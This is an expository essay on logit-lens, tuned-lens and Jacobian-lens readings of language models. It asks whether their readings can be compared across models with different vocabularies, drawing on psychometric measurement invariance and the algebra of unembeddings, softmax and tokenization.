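# Whether logit-lens and similar readings can be compared across language models with different vocabularies

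## Decoding a model's intermediate layers into words

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt by assigning a probability to every unit of text that could come next. Nearly all such models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer passes the next a set of vectors, one for each position in the text. Each vector, called a *hidden state*, is a list of thousands of numbers that no one can read directly. A *lens* turns a hidden state from an earlier layer into words by applying the part of the model that normally converts the final layer's hidden states into predictions. This gives researchers a short list of words for each layer, so they can follow how the output takes shape.

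Researchers also use lenses to compare models, concluding from the readings that one model arrives at an answer earlier than another, or that one works through English and the other does not. But each model has its own vocabulary and its own way of scoring the words in it. A difference between two readings may therefore come from the models or from the instrument, meaning everything used to turn a hidden state into the word or number a researcher records. Researchers need to know how the instrument works to tell these apart.

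### From prompt to prediction

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens and applied it to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. One test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which contains the phrase "model with 175 billion".

The *tokenizer* first cuts the text into *tokens*, units that can be whole words or fragments; GPT-2's tokenizer splits the name "GPT" into "G" and "PT". The full list of tokens is the *vocabulary*, and GPT-2's has 50,257 entries. An embedding matrix then replaces each token with a vector, of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2. That number is the model's width. The model's 48 layers revise the vector by adding to it:

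$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is whatever the layer computes, partly from the states at earlier positions.

After the last layer, $L$, three operations remain. The final normalization brings the vector to a standard size. One common form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation; another, RMSNorm, only divides by their root mean square. In both, a learned factor then stretches or shrinks each entry. Next comes the *unembedding*, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token. The inner product of a token's row $w_v$ with the normalized state is that token's score, or logit. Finally the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

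$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(w_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L))}{\sum_u \exp(w_u \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L))}$$

The hidden states at every layer have the same width as those at the last layer, so one can apply the same three operations at any layer. After "model with 175", GPT-2's final output gave the highest probability to a comma, which was wrong. At an earlier layer, the top token was "million".

### Three lenses

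That is all the logit lens does:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The logit lens shows what the model would output if computation stopped at a given layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this as setting all later updates $F$ in the sum above to zero.

The logit lens was not guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a network could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then produce nonsense. Training discourages such rotations for two reasons. Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, so the network can easily learn to keep the same coordinates, and the usual penalty on large weights favors many small changes over a few big ones.

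Even this simplest lens has several versions. Belrose and colleagues use the formula above. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), and *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) both omit the normalization, while nostalgebraist plotted the states after the normalization but before its learned factor. Under RMSNorm, leaving out the division makes the probabilities sharper or flatter but keeps the tokens in the same order, while leaving out the learned factor can change the order as well.

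The bigger problem is that hidden states drift, so the same direction in the vector space may carry different information at layer 10 and at layer 30. Belrose and colleagues found several reasons for this. Later layers may add updates that are far from zero on average, so stopping early leaves out a constant that the output stage depends on. A few entries of the vector, which they call rogue dimensions, vary far more than the rest, but only at some layers. In Pythia 12B, an openly released model, two of them appear at layer 4 and far outweigh all the other entries. Even with those two removed, the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how the entries vary together, changed steadily with depth. More generally, this matrix often changes sharply at the final layer. An unembedding trained only on final states can therefore decode earlier ones incorrectly, and on some models the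 logit lens fails altogether.

Their remedy, the *tuned lens*, puts a learned correction in front of the same output stage:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ together form an affine map, one per layer. Training starts from the identity, where the tuned lens and the logit lens coincide, and adjusts the map to minimize the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q_\ell$:

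$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the lens gives low probability to tokens that have high probability under the model. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The unembedding stays fixed, which keeps the correction small. For the largest GPT-2, each layer's $A_\ell$ has about 2.6 million parameters, while a new unembedding for each layer would need about 80 million. The correction appears to track the drift. A map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually works on neighboring layers with little added error, and the error rises as the covariances of the two layers diverge (the rank correlation between added error and similarity is −0.78).

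Unlike the logit lens, the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output from an intermediate state as well as possible, and it can do this well without describing that state. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) examined the tuned lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In roughly the first third of the layers, $A_\ell$ was effectively the identity, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came only from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

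Gurnee and colleagues proposed the *Jacobian lens* instead. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities: it records how much each entry of the final state moves when one nudges each entry of an earlier state. For a single prompt it mixes a model's general disposition to produce a word with the particular use of a concept in that context, so they average over many prompts, over the position $t$ of the nudge, and over the same and all later positions $t'$:

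$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The standard recipe uses a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the formula becomes the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is set to the identity, and that the two lenses are the same at the last layer. The lens shows which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to output, now or later. *Silent Alarm* (2026) therefore warns against reading the lens's probabilities as a next-token prediction. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) found that both fitted lenses also depend on the text used to fit them, which can change the top token for the same hidden state.

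An average can be unlike anything it averages. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, showed this for the Jacobians of four open models and worked out what survives. For a direction $v$ of unit length,

$$\|J_\ell v\| = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

where $a$ is the average size of the effect of a nudge along $v$, $\rho_\tau$ (between 0 and 1) measures how constant the effect is from one later position to the next, and $\rho_c$ (also between 0 and 1) how constant it is from one context to another. A direction with a large effect that points one way in a legal text and another way in computer code mostly cancels out. So a concept's absence from a Jacobian-lens reading is rather weak evidence of its absence from the model. Their definition, incidentally, averages over later positions only, where that of Gurnee and colleagues includes the current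 one.

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues applied the three lenses to Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a prompt that requires the model to get to "Mars" before it can answer "red". They number layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of depth. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward and never ranked "Mars" first. With the same model and prompt, the model therefore appears to have the answer at an earlier layer under the tuned lens than under the other two.

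### What researchers take from a lens

A lens gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every layer and position, which is too much data to use directly, so researchers summarize it. The most common summary is the top token. nostalgebraist thought this gave too narrow a view of the distribution, and also plotted the rank of the model's final top token at each layer and the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one. Others report the entropy, $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, which is low when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability and high when it is spread over many.

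Researchers often want to track a particular word, and they must then decide what counts as that word. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which looks for named entities in the middle layers, takes the first token of each content word in the name and keeps the best rank among them. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* adds up the probabilities of synonyms in each of 13 languages and applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) work with Japanese and Chinese words that may take several tokens. They read the first token's probability at a given layer, feed that token to the model, read the second token's probability at the same layer, and multiply the probabilities.

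Another common measure is the layer at which an answer appears. In one of nostalgebraist's tests, the text repeats a phrase ending in "plasma". GPT-2 predicts the repetition correctly, but the word ranks first only in the very last layers. A looser variant, pass@k, counts a concept as found if it is among the top $k$ tokens at any layer.

Some studies classify tokens by language instead. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) does this with the top five tokens on English science questions. Manual inspection showed mostly Japanese tokens in the model CAT-Thinking and many Chinese tokens in the models Qwen-3 and Swallow. However, the published counts distinguish only English from non-English, because Japanese and Chinese share so many characters.

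### What differs between two models

All of these quantities depend on the model's own vocabulary, and vocabularies differ because tokenizers learn them from data. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) illustrates this with the string "she_shakes_shoes". The first merge joins "s" and "h", the second joins "_" and "sh", and the third joins "e" and "s", giving "sh e _sh a k es _sh o es". A different training text would have produced different merges, so the same word would be split into different pieces.

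In one comparison of ten tokenizers, vocabulary size ranged from about 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. The configuration file for a 32-layer Qwen3.5 model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 248,320. Vocabularies also differ in which tokens they contain, though those of Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which come from different developers, are very similar because both build on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Coverage of languages other than English varies widely. A Hindi sentence takes 7.5 times as many tokens as its English translation with GPT-2's tokenizer, 2.6 times as many with Llama 3's and 1.6 times as many with GPT-4o's. GPT-2's tokens contain only 195 different characters from the class that includes most Chinese and Japanese writing, compared with 3,639 for Llama 3's.

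A lens can output only tokens, so it can't directly show a concept that has no token of its own. Gurnee and colleagues state that their lens is restricted to concepts with single-token names. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. Barez and colleagues give the harder example of "photoperiodism". If only "photo" appears, the reader can't tell which word it belongs to.

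Each model also learns its own unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token and one column per hidden dimension. Some models, including GPT-2, reuse the embedding matrix as the unembedding. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that the smallest model in that family does this and the two larger ones do not, although all three have a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens. The normalization before the unembedding may be LayerNorm or RMSNorm, and each model learns its own factors for it.

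The three Ministral models also differ in depth and width, with 26, 34 and 40 layers and widths of 3,072, 4,096 and 5,120. Vectors of different widths cannot be subtracted from each other, and even at equal width there is no reason to expect the entries to correspond between separately trained models. Much of the appeal of lenses is that they turn these vectors into words, which at least look comparable.

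Researchers commonly compare layers across models by converting layer numbers to percentages of total depth, but a lens's quality also depends on how far a layer is from the state the lens targets. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports this problem in Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs its 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at the final state produced only punctuation for the first three passes, while lenses aimed at the end of each pass produced meaningful content from the second pass on. Wang and Reid therefore compare models only at layers equally far from the lens's target.

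Zhong and colleagues gave several models a prompt asking for the Japanese translation of the French word "musique", which is 音楽. They applied the logit lens to Llama 2 and LLM-jp, which both have 40 layers and a width of 5,120. From layer 20 upward, Llama 2's top tokens passed through English on the way to the answer, while LLM-jp's were mainly Japanese. Zhong and colleagues attribute the contrast to training data, which is about 90% English and 0.1% Japanese for Llama 2 and half English, half Japanese for LLM-jp. They may well be right, but the vocabularies also differ. Llama 2's has 32,000 tokens and LLM-jp's has 96,867, presumably including many more Japanese words, and the logit lens can show only tokens in a model's own vocabulary. It is therefore unclear how much of the contrast lies in the hidden states and how much would disappear if both models could be read through the same vocabulary.

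## Measurement invariance and how it applies to lenses

Comparing Llama 2 with LLM-jp raises a problem that psychologists faced long before language models existed. If pupils in Japan outscore pupils in the United States on a mathematics test, they may know more mathematics, or the translation may have made some questions easier. In psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, the property that rules out the second explanation is called *measurement invariance*.

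### The definition

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, set out the definition now in general use, which he took from an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. A test is measurement invariant if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. With $X$ for the score, $W$ for the trait and $V$ for the group:

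$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

$F$ is the probability of a score no higher than $x$. The left side is this probability for someone with trait level $w$ in group $v$, while the right side depends only on the trait level. So once we know a person's trait level, knowing their group doesn't help predict their score.

The definition allows the groups to differ on the trait. Japanese pupils may well be better at mathematics on average, and the test is still invariant if group makes no difference to the scores of equally good pupils. Invariance also depends on how people are grouped. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between the sexes but not when each sex is divided by age. He regarded invariance as an idealization that is very useful for building theories but impossible to establish finally in practice.

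### Four levels of invariance

Nobody can observe the trait directly, so psychometricians test for invariance through a model of how the trait produces scores. The simplest has one trait, or factor:

$$x_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score on item $j$, and $\theta_i$ is that person's level of the trait. The intercept $\tau_j$ is the expected score when the trait is zero, and the loading $\lambda_j$ is how much the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else that affects the score. Researchers fit this model in each group and check how much of it is the same across groups.

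| Level | What is equal across groups | What one may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which trait | The structure of the trait, but no amounts |
| Metric (or weak) | The above, and the loadings | Changes and spreads on the trait |
| Scalar (or strong) | The above, and the intercepts | Group averages |
| Strict | The above, and the error variances | Individuals, in Meredith's view |

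Temperature scales illustrate the difference between the middle two levels, metric and scalar invariance. Celsius and Kelvin have metric invariance without scalar invariance because they share a unit but have different zero points. A rise of 10 degrees means the same on both, but a reading of 290 does not. Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ in their units, so even rises are not comparable.

Meredith's case for the strict level comes from hiring and admissions. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally qualified, but the test is noisier for one of them. More of that group's scores will lie far from the average, so a high cutoff will admit more of its members. He concluded that strict invariance is essential for anyone who uses tests in practice, while scientists can also learn from the weaker levels. Most researchers have accepted a weaker level. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the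 Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, agree with Meredith and cite a review of applied psychology in which 99% of studies checked the loadings, 49% the error variances and 12% the intercepts.

Tests tend to fail at the intercepts. Wu and colleagues took eighth-grade mathematics scores from a 1999 international study and compared seven countries in all 21 possible pairs, using five content areas, such as algebra and geometry, as the items. All 21 pairs passed the configural test and 19 passed the metric test, but only seven passed the scalar test. Those seven were all pairs of culturally similar countries, such as Canada and New Zealand or Japan and Korea. None of the 12 pairs that crossed the two cultural groups passed, so the test did not support comparing their averages. The results also depend on the statistical criterion. The traditional chi-squared test, which becomes harder to pass as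 samples grow, would have rejected scalar invariance for all 21 pairs, while a common rule of thumb would have accepted it for 19.

Even scalar invariance leaves a gap, because it concerns the step from trait to score, whereas anyone reading a score reasons from score to trait. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, worked out the difference. For two people with the same total score, one from a reference group $R$ and one from a second group $F$, the expected trait levels differ by

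$$\Delta = \kappa_F(1-\omega_F) + (\omega_F - \omega_R)\,C$$

where $\kappa_F$ is the second group's average on the trait (with the reference group's set to zero), $\omega$ is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the trait, and $C$ is the score's distance from the reference group's average, in units of the trait. If the second group's average is 0.5 and $\omega$ is 0.8 in both groups, the gap is 0.1. A noisy score is only partial evidence about a person, so the best estimate lies somewhere between the score and the average of the person's group. The gap shrinks as the test becomes more reliable.

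### A worked example

Suppose two instruments measure without error a trait $\theta$ that runs from 0 to 1. Instrument A reads $0.1 + 0.8\theta$ and instrument B reads $0.3 + 0.4\theta$.

At $\theta = 0.5$, A and B both read 0.5, so a check at that level alone would not reveal the bias. At $\theta = 0.8$, A reads 0.74 and B reads 0.62, although the trait level is the same. A reading of 0.62 means $\theta = 0.65$ for A and $\theta = 0.8$ for B. The bias reverses below $\theta = 0.5$. At $\theta = 0.2$, for example, A reads 0.26 and B reads 0.38.

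Comparing changes in the readings is no safer here than comparing their levels, because the loadings differ too. As $\theta$ goes from 0.5 to 0.8, A's reading rises by 0.24 and B's by 0.12.

Now suppose A and B are lenses on two models, and $\theta$ rises linearly in both from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. A researcher who says the answer arrives when the reading passes 0.6 will place it at 62.5% of depth with A and at 75% with B. The model read with A will seem to reach the answer earlier by an eighth of the total depth, even though $\theta$ is the same in both models at every depth.

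If we knew the two lines, we could compare the readings despite the lack of invariance, by subtracting 0.3 from B's and dividing the result by 0.4. But $\theta$ is hidden, so we have to infer the lines from the same readings we want to interpret.

### Biased items and anchors

Invariance can fail for some items and hold for others. An item shows *differential item functioning* if people with the same level of the trait tend to respond to it differently depending on their group. In the one-factor model, the item then has a different intercept or loading in each group. Meredith traced much of this to secondary traits that the test's designers were not interested in. For example, an arithmetic problem about baseball also measures knowledge of baseball, and if the groups differ in that knowledge, the item will look biased.

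To find such items one needs others that work alike in both groups, and the algebra shows why. Replace $\theta$ in one group with $a + b\theta'$:

$$\tau_j + \lambda_j\theta = (\tau_j + \lambda_j a) + (\lambda_j b)\,\theta'$$

The scores are identical, but the intercepts, loadings and trait levels have all changed, so scores alone can't determine the zero point and unit of the trait in each group. The analyst has to assume that some items work the same way in every group, and these items are called *anchors*. If the anchors all favor one group in the pattern this equation describes, the bias becomes part of the estimated difference between the groups, and no analysis of those items will reveal it.

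*Partial invariance* is the usual compromise. Some items, the anchors, keep the same intercepts and loadings in all groups, while the other items get their own in each group. Comparisons of group averages then rest on the anchors, so researchers must decide which items can serve as anchors. *Measurement Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) lists several methods for finding unsuitable items, including the modification index, which estimates how much dropping a given constraint would improve the model's fit. With more than two groups, each pair may end up with different anchors, so the comparison of A with B may rest on different items than the comparison of A with C.

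### Personality tests for language models

Researchers have already applied Meredith's definition to language models' answers rather than their hidden states. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 two questionnaires that psychologists use to measure five broad personality traits, including extraversion.

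Such questionnaires pair statements with their opposites, so a person who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". Sühr and colleagues measured the tendency to agree with both, on a five-point scale. The average was close to zero among about a million human respondents, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for the other two models.

For the second questionnaire, of 60 statements, they had each language model answer as 100 different invented people, because the answers hardly varied otherwise. They then checked whether the answers followed the five-trait structure. On a fit index where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is acceptable, the three language models scored between 0.24 and 0.58. The human benchmark, which came from the other questionnaire, reached only 0.71, so this comparison is weaker evidence against the language models than it looks. A more elaborate statistical model, with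 three sub-traits per trait and an extra factor for the tendency to agree, separates humans from language models more clearly. It fits human answers acceptably or nearly so, but the estimation never converged for the language models.

Metric and scalar invariance can be tested only across groups that the factor model already fits. It fitted none of the language models, so Sühr and colleagues could not run these tests. Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of how well the items of a test agree with each other, still looked excellent. In one set-up it was 0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.87 for humans, but items can agree because they share a bias.

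*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, illustrates the failure with the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". The item's loading on open-mindedness is 0.60 in a human sample and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4, so the trait explains about 36% of the variance in the human answers and 6% in GPT-4's. Larger studies give similar results. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Scores on statements and on their opposites correlated negatively in humans, as they should (−0.69 to −0.82), but positively in the models (0.61 to 0.81).

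Sühr and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that we can't assume invariance between two models, just as we can't between humans and models. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on legal questions would raise its average score, but it would be absurd to conclude that its general intelligence had risen.

### A lens as a test

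For lenses, the groups are models. An item is a prompt paired with a target word, such as a request for the Japanese translation of "musique" paired with 音楽. Every layer of a model yields a reading on every item, so each layer is a test-taker and its reading is the score. The trait is whatever the researcher says the layer holds, such as the answer or the concept of music. Invariance means that whenever a layer in one model and a layer in another hold the answer or concept equally strongly, the lens gives readings with the same distribution.

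Different claims require different levels of invariance. Researchers need equal loadings to conclude that an answer builds up faster in one model than in another because its probability rises more steeply through the layers. They need equal intercepts as well to claim that one model holds an answer more strongly at a given depth or reaches a fixed threshold earlier. The claim that a language is nearly absent from a model's middle layers also requires equal intercepts, because a low reading may just reflect a low intercept. A researcher who compares two models on a single prompt is inferring a hidden state from one noisy reading, which is the problem Sočan describes.

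Comparing layers within one model can raise the same invariance problem, because layers can also be groups in Meredith's sense. Hidden states drift from layer to layer, so the layer where a reading peaks may only be the layer where the lens works best.

### Where the comparison with tests breaks down

Pupils taking a school examination all get the same questions and marking scheme, but in a lens comparison each model has its own vocabulary, normalization and unembedding, so the group and the instrument change together. The closest case in psychometrics is a translated test, where Japanese pupils see only the Japanese version. Psychometricians analyze such tests using anchors, which are items assumed to work the same way in both versions. The obvious anchors for lenses are words that form a single token in both vocabularies. However, each model scores a shared token with its own row of the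 unembedding and against the rest of its own vocabulary. The same word can therefore have a different intercept and loading in each model, and all the anchors can differ in this way at once.

Treating layers as test-takers also gives very few cases, only 80 for two models with 40 layers each. Neighboring layers are far from independent, because each layer only adds an update to the one before. The hidden state for a fixed prompt is the same on every run, so any variation has to come from using many prompts, much as Sühr and colleagues had to create variation with invented people.

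A claim about a kind of model, such as models trained on text that is half Japanese, would need a sample of such models, but a representative sample is hard to define. Sühr and colleagues count roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, many of them derived from a handful of pretrained ones. Meredith, writing about people, had already called the idea of a parent population "slippery at best".

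The most serious weakness is the definition of the trait. Sühr and colleagues adopt a definition under which a measurement is valid if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the measurement. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, similarly asks researchers to define what they are measuring and to state which transformations of the numbers preserve their meaning. Lens studies often do neither. If the trait is "what this model would output if computation stopped here", the logit lens measures it by definition, and the question of invariance hardly arises. But comparing two models then means comparing two hypothetical outputs, vocabulary included. If the trait is "the concept this model is using at this layer", it exists apart from the lens, and the preceding discussion of invariance applies. Researchers can easily measure the first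 trait but write as if they had measured the second.

### Is invariance necessary?

Some researchers dispute that comparisons require invariance, most sharply in the study of values across countries. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that failures of invariance come largely from the arithmetic of closed-ended scales. When a group's average lies near the top of a scale, its answers have little room to vary, so the correlations among items change even if everyone understands the questions the same way.

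Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. One disagreement is about how a score relates to its components. The factor model is *reflective*, meaning that the trait causes the answers. Welzel and colleagues treat their values index as *formative*, meaning that the components make up the quantity, as prices make up a cost-of-living index. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's group doesn't give enough theory to justify this choice or discuss how much harder it makes validation. Welzel's group defended its position in *Against the Mainstream*, offering a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on closed-ended scales produce non-invariance by themselves. In their view, the standard tests are therefore inconclusive wherever the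 averages differ.

Meredith had described something close to this in 1993. If scores follow an S-shaped curve and each group occupies a different stretch of it, a straight line will fit each group fairly well, but with different loadings. Lens probabilities follow such a curve when the other tokens' scores are fixed. Raising a token's score by 0.1 then adds about 0.025 to a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.005 to a probability of 0.95, so two models with identical instruments could show a fivefold difference in loadings. The critics are therefore right about lenses too when they say that unequal loadings on a probability scale don't prove that the instruments differ.

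Other critics object mainly to the strictness of the requirement. Didenko and colleagues list Funder and Gardiner among several authors who consider strict invariance too restrictive for comparative work. Bratt, in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, also cites Funder and Gardiner when discussing a practical drawback of the factor scores these analyses produce. The scale of the scores differs between data sets, so they are poorly suited to showing country differences and changes over time together.

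Another statistical objection is that two groups can be compared even when invariance fails. The gap between them then varies from item to item, but one could define the difference as the average gap over a fixed list of items. A drug can likewise have a meaningful average effect although it helps some patients more than others. The data cannot show whether this average or a comparison through selected anchor items is right, because both rest on an assumption about the zero point of the trait. Dropping the items that behave differently may even make the comparison worse, if the difference is part of what the test is meant to capture.

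This defense works best for a fixed questionnaire whose biases point in different directions. It is much weaker for lenses, where a single feature of the instrument can shift nearly all the items in the same direction. If one vocabulary contains few Japanese words, the readings for most Japanese targets will be worse, and averaging over more of them won't help.

Comparing rankings instead of scores doesn't solve this either. Didenko and colleagues tested twenty models on scenarios about cultural values and found that the models' ranking stayed stable across topics, roles, languages and sampling temperatures, even when the scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. That is useful to know about a questionnaire, but a ranking of lens readings could be just as stable because of bias in a model's unembedding, which is the same for every prompt.

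Bratt also asks whether a test of invariance can detect a case where the measures are known to be incomparable, as any such test should. Survey researchers have to find such a case, but language model researchers can create one by changing the unembedding or the vocabulary without changing the hidden states.

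## What changes in a lens reading when only the vocabulary changes

If one changes a model's unembedding or vocabulary and keeps its hidden states, algebra alone settles which lens readings stay the same. Let $x = \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$ be the normalized state that a lens multiplies by the unembedding. Token $v$ then has the logit $s_v = w_v \cdot x$ and the probability

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{s_v}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_u e^{s_u}$$

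The rest of the vocabulary enters only through $Z$. Since $Z$ is the same for every token, it cancels when we divide one probability by another:

$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = s_a - s_b = (w_a - w_b)\cdot x$$

This logit difference depends on the state and on two rows of the unembedding, and on no other token.

### Changes that keep the vocabulary

Suppose we rotate every hidden state in a model by the same orthogonal matrix $Q$, which turns vectors without changing their lengths. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, which depends only on its length, so the normalized state becomes $Qx$. If we rotate the unembedding to match, the logits stay the same:

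$$(W_U Q^\top)(Qx) = W_U x$$

The rest of the network can also compensate for the rotation. *QuaRot* (2024), a paper on compressing models, relies on a theorem by Ashkboos and colleagues that one can rotate a transformer's weights and the states between its layers without changing its output. *ARO* (2026) points out that the embeddings, all the layers and the unembedding must share one rotation. The logit lens would fail in nostalgebraist's thought experiment because the rotation there differs from layer to layer.

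The learned factor in the normalization stretches entries one at a time, which does not commute with a rotation. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one can first multiply this factor into the next weight matrix. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out one direction, so one must first rewrite a model with LayerNorm in an equivalent RMSNorm form. Moving the factor into the unembedding preserves the model's computation but changes the reading of any lens that skips the factor, so that reading partly reflects how someone chose to store the weights.

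Fitted lenses can be rotated along with the model. If $Q$ rotates the hidden states, the Jacobian lens's matrix becomes $QJ_\ell Q^\top$, and the same substitution works for a tuned lens. A rotated copy of a model therefore gives the same lens readings even though its hidden states contain different numbers, which is an advantage of lenses over comparing hidden states entry by entry.

Adding one vector $c$ to every row of the unembedding shifts every logit by the same amount, $c \cdot x$, where $x$ is the hidden state. Differences between logits therefore don't change. Probabilities don't either, because the softmax cancels the shift, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) note in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. But the raw logits do change, by an amount that depends on $x$, so a raw logit may rise steadily through the layers entirely because of $c$. Nielsen and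 colleagues remove this ambiguity by subtracting the mean row from every row, which makes the logits sum to zero. This works within one vocabulary, but with two vocabularies the means are taken over different tokens, so the centered logits have different zero points.

Google's Gemma 2 models add a step after the unembedding. Their technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives the formula, a soft cap that keeps the final logits between −30 and 30:

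$$s \leftarrow 30\tanh(s/30)$$

At least one Gemma 4 model has the same cap. Logits of 2 and 4 hardly change, but logits of 20 and 25 become 17.5 and 20.5, which cuts the odds between the two tokens from 148 to 1 to about 20 to 1. The cap preserves the order of the tokens but changes their logits, probabilities and entropy. It also makes the probabilities depend on the common vector $c$, because larger logits are compressed more. A gap of 2 shrinks to 1.98 between logits of 2 and 4, and to 1.17 between logits of 22 and 24.

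A lens that applies only the normalization and the unembedding will not reproduce the probabilities of a model with such a cap, even at the last layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of interventions on hidden states, gives a formula for the largest effect of an intervention. The formula was off by a median of 28% on Gemma-2's two-label tasks, compared with 2.1% to 5.6% on models without a cap. Removing the cap, with the same weights and hidden states, accounted for most of the difference.

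### Adding, splitting and merging tokens

Now suppose the vocabulary gains new tokens while the old rows stay as they are. $Z$ grows, and every old token's probability shrinks by the same factor, $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the total probability of the new tokens. Logit differences between old tokens stay the same, and so does their order. An old token's rank in the whole vocabulary can only stay the same or get worse. The entropy becomes

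$$H' = (1-\pi)H + h(\pi) + \pi H_{\mathrm{new}}$$

where $H_{\mathrm{new}}$ is the entropy among the new tokens alone and $h(\pi) = -\pi\log\pi - (1-\pi)\log(1-\pi)$. The first term is smaller than the old entropy and the other two add to it, so the total can go either way. The KL divergence between the final output and an intermediate reading also changes, because the two layers may give the new tokens different shares.

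Splitting a token can change which token ranks first, even if each word's total probability stays the same. Say one word has 40% of the probability and another has 30%. If a different vocabulary has separate tokens for the first word's capitalized and lower-case forms, with 20% each, the other word now ranks first.

Merging the two forms would restore the original order, but no single unembedding row can do this exactly for every state $x$. The merged token would need the logit $\log(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2})$, which is not linear in $x$, and an unembedding row can produce only linear logits.

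| Quantity | Rotate all states and the unembedding | Add one vector to every row (no cap) | Cap the final logits | Add tokens, keep old rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Logit difference | Same | Same | Changes | Same |
| Order of the old tokens | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Rank in the whole vocabulary | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Probability | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
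| Entropy | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |

The rank order of tokens changes least of the quantities in the table when only the vocabulary changes, and some scores for comparing models use ranks. Probability and entropy, which lens studies often report, change much more.

### The entropy ceiling

Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, at $\log_2 V$ bits for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. This maximum is 14.97 bits for Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, 15.40 for the 43,176 of Swallow (a Japanese model built from Llama 2), 16.56 for LLM-jp's 96,867, and 17.97 for a vocabulary of 256,000. A completely uninformative reading would therefore have 3 bits more entropy with the largest of these vocabularies than with the smallest.

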